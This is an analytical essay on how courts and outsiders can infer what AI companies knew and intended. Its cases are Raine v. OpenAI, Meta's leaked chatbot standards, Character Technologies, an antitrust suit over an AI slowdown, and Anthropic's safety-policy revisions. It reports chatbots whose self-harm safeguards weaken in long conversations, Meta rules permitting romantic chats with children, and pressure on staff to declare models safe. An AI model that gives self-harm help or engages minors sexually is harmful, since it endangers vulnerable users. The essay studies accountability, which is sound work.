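| Safeguards weaken in long conversations | An OpenAI blog post of 26 August 2025 | That OpenAI knew this by that date |

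The allegations about Altman matter most for establishing his own state of mind, but they have the least evidence behind them. The lawyers allege that he overruled the safety staff, then quote an employee who complained about the early planning of a launch party. That employee blamed "they" without naming Altman. The Raines also rely on William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who described rushed safety work, but he left the company in February 2024 and so could not have watched the final tests of GPT-4o. They also allege that every director who voted to fire Altman in 2023 was forced out, but Adam D'Angelo, who voted to fire him, stayed on the board. These mistakes are a reason to wait for the testimony, though they do not make the main allegations false.

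The evidence about the quality of the tests is stronger. In August 2025, OpenAI published figures showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% when they held longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-message tests before the launch. If so, the people who designed the tests may have been negligent, since customers have long conversations with chatbots. To prove that those people knew about the weakness in May 2024, the Raines would need evidence that somebody had run or proposed the longer test by then.

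OpenAI wrote in its blog post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. That is close to an admission of knowledge, but again the date is unclear. Even the Raines' lawyers say the company may have found the flaw either before the launch or in the months afterwards. If it found the flaw afterwards, it could still be reckless for keeping the model on sale, but that decision may have involved different people from the decision to launch.

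### From haste to intent

In a press summary, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the family's lawyers said the amended complaint changed the case from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The original complaint alleged that OpenAI was in too much of a hurry to test its product, and the lawyers now allege that it deliberately removed a protection.

The lawyers rely on three versions of OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT. Guidelines from 2022 told it to refuse requests for certain content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a rulebook for its models' behavior, which told ChatGPT to give people in distress space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about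 taking extra care in risky situations.

The rules are good evidence that somebody at OpenAI intended ChatGPT to keep talking to people who mentioned suicide. Altman has described the Model Spec as showing "how we intend for the model to behave". But the published text does not explain why OpenAI wanted this. The Raines believe it wanted people to spend more time with the product. OpenAI's staff may instead have thought a flat refusal would make a desperate person feel rejected. Drafts of the rules could help settle the question, particularly if the people writing them discussed usage figures or consulted doctors.

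In their press summary, the lawyers at Edelson PC make the rules look worse than they were. They leave out that under the May 2024 version, ChatGPT also had to provide crisis resources and encourage people to seek support, although they quote that instruction in the complaint. They also say the February 2025 version weakened the ban on encouraging self-harm to a mere instruction to take care, but they acknowledge in the complaint that under this version ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

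The new theory is also in tension with the old one. The Raines allege both that the early launch forced OpenAI to write contradictory rules in a hurry and that the company changed its rules strategically to keep people engaged. Plaintiffs can put forward competing explanations, and both could be partly true, but the more a jury believes that the rules were rushed, the less reason it has to believe that they were part of a plan.

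The legal change is smaller than the announcement suggests. The complaint makes seven claims, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and none requires proof that OpenAI meant to hurt anyone. The request for punitive damages still alleges "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, which is much closer to recklessness than to purpose. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that the new theory could increase the damages. A jury may well punish OpenAI more severely if it thinks the company chose to remove a protection than if it thinks the company ran out of time.

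As evidence of intent, the published rules could prove at most that the people who approved them meant to keep the conversation going. Combined with evidence of internal warnings, the rules might also prove that those people consciously accepted a serious danger. Nothing in the rules suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a user to die. The Raines would also need to connect the decision to Altman or someone else senior enough to be a managing agent under California law.

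### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's argument that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. This defence is mainly about causation, so if a jury accepted it, OpenAI could win even if its executives had been reckless.

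The 100 referrals also bear on what OpenAI knew. They suggest that its safeguards often worked, but also that its software repeatedly detected that something was wrong. The Raines allege that a separate moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If no employee read those flags, OpenAI knew about him only in the sense that Diamantis proposed, in which a company can know what its automated systems have detected. Under the ordinary rules, the Raines would have a stronger argument if they could show that an employee knew such flags usually led to no action.

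In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is a reasonable response to the claim that OpenAI knew one man's intentions, but a weaker one to the claim that executives knew some of its hundreds of millions of users would be dangerous or in danger.

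The Raines' lawyers make that broader claim using a remark from an interview Altman gave in September 2025, months after Adam's death. He estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. This was a rough calculation that assumed 15,000 people die by suicide each week and a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT, and it did not draw on OpenAI's records. The remark shows that Altman had thought about the scale of the problem by then, but not what he knew when he launched GPT-4o.

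No court has decided these questions. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) of 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. He also paused the cases, including any arguments about whether the complaints were legally adequate, until a trial judge took over. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day, described families who were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

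Judges elsewhere have mostly decided where cases should be heard, as in two rulings that were not about what OpenAI knew. In April a federal judge refused to put a lawsuit concerning Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, on hold for a related case in state court (Daily Journal, 2026). In September another federal judge returned Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman to state court (Dickerson, 2026).

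More states have since sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not, and cite whistleblowers as evidence that it should have known about the dangers. Iowa also objects to the way OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The eight states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the complaints do not independently confirm one another.

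Oregon followed with its own suit in November, seeking at least $2 billion. The headline of OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) uses "knowingly", which is stronger than the eight states' "should have". The whistleblowers' evidence would be much stronger proof of knowledge if they could name the executives they had warned.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

The best document about a company's rules for chatbots is *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz published parts of it in August 2025. The acceptable behaviour included engaging a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved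 it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that such conversations should never have been allowed and that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed the examples after Horwitz asked about them. Stone also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

The document also set limits on how a chatbot could describe younger children, which suggests that somebody had thought about where to draw the line, rather than carelessly including one bad example. The approvals show that several departments formally accepted the rules, but a busy lawyer could have approved a document of that length without reading every page. To prove that a particular approver knew about the passage, an investigator would need that person's comments on a draft or an email discussing it.

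On French's theory, the document is strong evidence of Meta's intentions, because people in the right roles approved it and contractors used it in their work. Meta says it was not the company's real policy. The contractors' grades for such conversations would be a good test of that claim. If contractors regularly marked the conversations as acceptable and no manager corrected them, the written rule was Meta's real policy.

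New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, filed in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram, produced evidence about more senior people. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that the state had filed in court about AI companions, which are chatbots with personalities that people can befriend or flirt with. Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in early 2024 to romantic companions that portrayed people under 18. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg thought Meta should be less restrictive than staff had proposed and should let adults have racier conversations. In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

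New Mexico argued that Zuckerberg had rejected his safety staff's advice. Stone replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents and that even these showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit companions away from younger users. The messages do contain that instruction. They could prove that he meant to give adults more freedom and, if he had heard his staff's objections, that he knew about the risk. They are much weaker evidence that he meant to expose children to sexual conversations.

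These messages are also secondhand accounts of what Zuckerberg thought. An employee who writes that the chief executive has decided something may be reporting an order, or repeating what a manager said to end an argument. The managers' notes and Zuckerberg's own testimony could show which of these happened. If he did make the decision, Meta would struggle to call it one man's private opinion, because he runs the company and controls the shareholder vote.

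A jury found in March 2026 that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict does not establish what Zuckerberg intended for AI companions. Meta had stopped teenagers from using its AI characters in January, while it worked on a new version with parental controls. This sensible precaution reveals little about what its executives had thought two years earlier.

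### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed a close attachment to one of Character Technologies' chatbots. In a petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, her lawyers described the case as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start Character Technologies, and Garcia argued that both companies understood the danger.

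In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the plaintiff's claims to proceed, including one that Google had helped Character Technologies cause the harm. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what Character Technologies' founders or anyone at Google had known. The founders' experience at Google might have proved that they knew about the general risks of such chatbots, but not that they knew about this boy.

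### When a leader's words count

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied on the leaders' public support for a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

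A chief executive's public statement about the business is usually admissible as evidence against the company, but only some statements reveal what the company intends. "The industry should slow down" is an opinion. "We will slow down if you do" is an offer, and a competitor who accepts it may have made an illegal agreement. When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic was pausing releases, he described a decision the company had made, and outsiders could check whether it followed through.

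The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete in one another's territories. They quoted one chief executive, Richard Notebaert, as saying that competing there might make "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court ruled that his statement and the companies' similar behaviour did not plausibly suggest an agreement, since each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. It also noted that the customers had left out Notebaert's remark to the same reporters that he doubted the business would be sustainable.

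The AI leaders also had independent reasons to favour a slowdown, such as fear of an accident. Amodei's request for an exemption could suggest that no agreement existed yet, although the subscribers could answer that it shows he knew an agreement would be illegal. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the lawsuit looks like the kind of delay the subscribers complained about, but the company had bad test results to explain it. Private messages in which executives at different companies promised each other to delay particular models would be much better evidence of an agreement than speeches.

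If the companies had an agreement, good motives might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work. The subscribers therefore have to prove that people with authority at different companies meant to commit those companies to a common plan, but not that anyone wanted to harm customers.

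Less than two months later, four campaign groups sued some of the same companies for not slowing down. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unlawful or unfair business practices, citing the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The companies could hardly have carried out a secret agreement to slow down while racing ahead as the campaigners describe. But they could have talked about slowing down without doing it, which is one more reason to treat a chief executive's speech as weak evidence of what a company intends.

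### What the court files leave out

Plaintiffs sue after something has gone wrong, so court files contain a lot about disastrous launches and very little about the flaws that staff found and fixed beforehand. Any defendant would make Stone's complaint about cherry-picking, but plaintiffs do choose the documents that help them most.

Disagreements about safety tend to produce more documents than routine decisions do, so a company's records are skewed even before lawyers select from them. When a tester finds a flaw and a manager agrees to fix it, they may exchange two short messages. If the manager refuses, the tester may write a long memo, appeal to an executive and complain to colleagues for weeks. Suppose a company makes 1,000 safety decisions in a year. If 950 are routine and produce two messages each, and 50 cause arguments and produce 40 messages each, the arguments account for 5% of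 the decisions but 2,000 of the 3,900 messages, or 51%. Someone who read a random sample of the messages would think that the company argued about safety half the time, and a plaintiff's lawyer skews the sample further by choosing messages that help the case.

Some conflict leaves no record. In *Epic Games v. Google*, a case about Google's app store, a federal judge found in 2023 that the company had failed to preserve employees' chat messages, many of which its system deleted after 24 hours. The judge later told jurors that they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. Employees who expect a lawsuit may also call instead of writing, or copy in a lawyer so that the company can try to keep the message confidential. If one company's records are more embarrassing than another's, the reason may be that its staff wrote more candidly.

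Lawsuits can also reveal caution, as when Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* about delays to models that OpenAI had never announced. Selective evidence is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. One genuine email can prove that a manager knew about a flaw before a particular launch, even if the plaintiff ignored many harmless emails. But to learn how often managers at that company ignore such warnings, an investigator would need the records of every launch over several years, including the uneventful ones. A plaintiff has little reason to request the full set, and a company that offered it would probably start with the launches that reflected best on it.

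## Inferring a company's aims from its conduct

Most people never see an AI company's internal messages, so they have to infer its aims from what it promises, what it releases and some of what it spends. The political scientist Graham Allison showed how much such inferences depend on assumptions about the organisation. He explained the crisis of October 1962 in three ways in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and later in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

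The most familiar way to explain a government's action is to treat the government as a single rational actor and look for a goal that would make the action sensible. In 1962 the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil, so putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba looks like a cheap way to catch up. But the crews who built the launch sites did not camouflage them, and American spy planes photographed the sites. It is hard to think of a goal that explains both shipping the missiles in secret and leaving the sites uncamouflaged.

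Allison's next explanation was that large organisations mostly do what their routines prepare them to do. Soviet crews built the missile sites in Cuba as they had built them at home, where nobody had needed to hide them. His last explanation was bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and influence. President Kennedy's advisers argued for days over whether to bomb the sites, and that argument led to the naval blockade. An action like this can be a compromise that nobody wanted at the start, so it may have no single reason.

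Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally is a good case for testing these explanations, because Karnofsky, an employee who led the change, described it at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he had pushed for the change for about a year.

### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had adequate safeguards in place. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would pause training any model that was as capable. It would also withdraw a released model if even temporary measures could not make it safe enough.

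A footnote weakened this promise. If a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February.

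| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot make a new model safe enough | Pause training or restrict the model until it can | No general commitment to pause |
| A competitor goes ahead with weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own | Anthropic may go ahead, with extra approvals if the comparison plays a major role |
| Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Pause, as in the first row | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
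| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Pause, as in the first row | Delay until Anthropic at least matches their overall standard |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No such commitment | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The new promises to delay therefore cover only very advanced models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and relax them if competitors did not follow, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower the safeguards it already had.

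Anthropic soon softened the change. In April it added that it might pause in other cases too, and under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it "would strongly consider" doing so. That wording does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

### Anthropic as a single actor

Viewed as a single rational actor, Anthropic has the stated goal of reducing risk from the whole industry, and it thinks pausing alone could increase that risk. Anthropic also gave more practical reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, and ambiguous results were unlikely to do that. American politics had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable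 to build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

Critics suspect that Anthropic instead aims to keep selling the best models. One commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the web forum LessWrong complained that others were ignoring an obvious conflict of interest, since Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public. A week before the change, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

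Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to pressure from the Pentagon, which wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on military uses of its models. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, before the dispute, which is evidence against that link. The dispute could still have affected when Anthropic announced the policy.

A company would drop the promise whether it wanted to reduce the industry's risk or protect its sales, so the decision alone cannot show which goal Anthropic had. But the two goals should lead to different behaviour afterwards. A company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign hard for it, and Williams and Freund thought in March that Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. They also listed promises it could have kept with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for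 its safety goals or board approval before it released its most capable models. Declining promises like these is better evidence of indifference to safety than dropping one that required a very large sacrifice.

They came to view the change more favourably as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and relied on the footnote, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because the footnote would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause anyway.

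### A routine that stopped working

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own. Much of his account is about routines. He says the old policy worked well when the goal was to stop users from tricking a model into helping with biological weapons. Engineers had to install filters, other staff had to deal with customers whom the filters wrongly blocked, and business partners had to run the same filters. A public goal gave them all a reason to cooperate.

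The next set of safeguards was so demanding that the urgency disappeared. Anthropic might have had to protect its models from foreign governments within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that without something close to a pause. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because finding that they had those capabilities would have forced the company to stop or slow down. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

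On this explanation, Anthropic dropped a rule that its staff could not carry out and replaced it with work they already knew how to do. The new Risk Reports extend a safeguards report that staff wrote in May 2025. Staff chose the new public goals partly by asking the people involved whether the work was feasible.

Karnofsky's evidence can also be read less favorably to Anthropic. A rule that places a heavy burden on a company after a finding of danger will always put pressure on whoever makes the finding. Anthropic removed much of that burden, but it could instead have let outsiders make the finding. Karnofsky replies that suitable independent reviewers were hard to find and that the company had almost no experience working with them.

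### A bargain among colleagues

Karnofsky describes the change as a long and difficult process in which people who saw early drafts asked many questions and staff debated whether goals without penalties would work as well as the old promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the board approved the changes only "very recently" before publication.

Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy and strongly supported nearly everything in the new version, but he was lukewarm about the commitments that depend on competitors. He thought they would do little good or harm, since Anthropic can rarely know how safe a competitor's models are. Someone else may therefore have wanted these commitments, and drafts and comments could show who.

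Bargaining could also explain why employees had described the old policy so differently. One LessWrong commenter recalled hearing from Anthropic staff, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later, but accepted that Karnofsky had never talked about it that way. These differing accounts look like deception if Anthropic is treated as having one mind, but each person may have been sincere if they had agreed on a text without agreeing on what it meant. Still, the company benefited from the stronger interpretation, and Williams and Freund fault it for not correcting the impression.

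Karnofsky is only one participant, and he has a financial interest in Anthropic because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. An account by a colleague who opposed the change would be a useful check on his.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A single actor with a settled goal | Leaders compared the options against that goal, and they make the same trade-off in other decisions |
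| Routines | Teams had tried and failed to carry out the old rule, and the new one closely follows their existing work |
| Bargaining | The text changed as different people joined the discussion, and particular clauses had particular sponsors |

The public evidence supports the explanations based on routines and bargaining better than it supports an explanation based on any particular goal. This is partly because Karnofsky wrote about his daily work, while nobody has published the leaders' discussions of revenue.

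### Money and computing power

Whether a company commits the resources needed to keep a promise is better evidence of its aims than the promise itself. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to its superalignment team's research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

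The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If that computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the total. The four years run until July 2027, so a slow start did not strictly break the promise. But disbanding the team after ten months made it much harder to believe that OpenAI still meant to keep it.

OpenAI's failure to keep the pledge does not prove that the pledge was insincere from the beginning. The people who announced it may have meant it, then lost the argument each time a product team needed the same chips. A log of requests and refusals would help show whether OpenAI made a false promise or gradually abandoned a sincere one. If the refusals began in the first month, before any unexpected shortage, insincerity would be more likely.

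A company's actual spending is better evidence of its aims than a pledge. OpenAI made a real sacrifice in 2026 when it gave up computing power to run its new monitors, but it did so after the Hugging Face breach, when it also had its reputation to protect.

### When safety costs money

A company can care about both safety and revenue, and outsiders learn little about its priorities until it has to give up some of one to get the other. Anthropic faced such a choice in November 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company would delay training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, added that it had postponed pre-training, the long first stage, until at least January. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no particular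 incident had prompted the decision.

After the February change, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had "no commitments, only statements of intent", and he predicted that it would release models almost regardless of the risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week delay helps to test his prediction. It is a real delay when new models arrive every few months, but he could reasonably answer that it is not an extended one.

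The delay is still evidence against the harshest reading of the February decision, since Anthropic held back even though its written policy no longer contained a general promise to do so. The timing weakens that evidence somewhat, because Anthropic had already raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier. In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would block companies from training or releasing models past certain thresholds without better safety, which would slow his competitors too.

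Meeting an easy goal is weaker evidence of a company's aims than meeting a hard one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to match everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic judged that it had achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a goal can motivate people even if there is no penalty for missing it, but the work did not require Anthropic to delay a product.

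### Whether a known fault stays

Once the people in charge know about a fault, leaving it alone is a choice. Under Bant's theory of systems intentionality, that choice carries great weight in court. Outsiders can apply the same test if they know when someone with authority learned of the fault, what a repair would have cost and what happened next. Leaving a cheap repair undone for a year is much stronger evidence of a company's priorities than being slow to make an expensive one.

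Revisions meant to fix a safety policy can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research. Version 2.2 had two thresholds, and the lower one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, which was compressing two years of progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's explanation that the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize" is believable.

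An outsider could check this explanation by applying every version of the threshold to the same model. If some revisions made the threshold easier to cross and others made it harder, Anthropic was probably trying to define it better. If each revision left the newest model just short of the threshold, that would suggest Anthropic was moving it to avoid crossing it. According to Engadget, Chris Painter, the director of METR, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect under the new policy, in which the danger could rise gradually without any one moment that made people stop.

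### How much a withdrawn promise proves

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is deliberately downgrading safety, and the company then withdraws a safety pledge. Suppose also that 60% of companies that are downgrading safety would withdraw such a pledge, and that 30% of other companies would do so too, perhaps because they had designed it badly. Out of 100 companies like this one, 30 are downgrading safety, and 18 of those withdraw the pledge. So do 21 of the other 70. The chance that a company which withdraws its pledge is downgrading safety is therefore

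(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

The withdrawal is evidence, but the innocent explanation is still slightly more likely. These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the first one. Someone who began at 10% would end at about 18%, and someone who began at 60% would end at 75%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the company.

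Later conduct can reverse the change. Suppose the company then delays a product even though the delay hurts its business, and companies that are not downgrading safety are three times as likely to do this as companies that are. The probability that the company is downgrading safety then falls from 46% to about 22%. Raising the original 30% above 90% would take five pieces of evidence, each as strong as the withdrawn pledge. These would have to be independent, so five news stories about the same withdrawal would count as one.

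### Three common mistakes

People often overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. After Anthropic's change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article searched for a published prediction and found none. Another replied that Yudkowsky had said it clearly in 2024 in front of about 30 people. That is decent evidence for those who were present, but a dated public prediction would have been better evidence for everyone else. Hindsight also makes warnings inside a company look clearer than they were, because investigators read the warning that came true but not the many that did not.

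It is a mistake to treat a company as one mind when its people disagree. If a safety researcher promises something in 2023 and a finance director cuts the budget for it in 2025, the company lied only if the people who made or approved the promise did not mean it at the time. It is also a mistake to excuse the company because nobody in particular decided anything, when its leaders could see the conflict and left it unresolved.

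People also infer intent from results, but a launch can injure someone even if the company decided on it carefully. A company that recklessly takes a 5% risk of disaster will avoid the disaster 19 times out of 20, and its record will then look the same as that of a company that took no risk. To judge a decision fairly, an investigator has to work out what the people who made it knew at the time.

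### Ratings and audits

Published ratings avoid some of these mistakes because they apply the same questions to every company, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published its AI Safety Index, in which expert reviewers graded the leading developers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. None received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

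Grades like these can show that one company publishes more than another or has fallen behind its own earlier standard, but they are much weaker evidence of a company's aims. A company might score badly because a secretive legal department keeps its excellent safeguards private, or score well for a good policy that nobody follows. Companies also learn what raises a grade, and their policy writers may improve the document without changing anyone's work. Williams and Freund make the related complaint that Anthropic mostly decides what to leave out of its new reports.

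A rating can be more useful as evidence of what a company knew. Once reviewers have published a specific criticism and the company has answered it, its executives cannot easily claim that they did not know about the problem. How they act on it over the following year is then a test of the kind described above, with a public starting date.

Auditors can see more than reviewers who rely on published documents, but they answer only the questions they are given. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass by fully complying with a weak policy, and dropping a difficult promise makes it easier to pass. The assessors now embedded at OpenAI study its models and monitoring, not why executives chose a launch date.

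An audit of a company's aims would need different records. The auditor would look at every request from a safety team for more time, staff or computing power, including those that managers granted without argument. For each request, the auditor would need to know who answered it, what they decided and what the company did with any resources it withheld.
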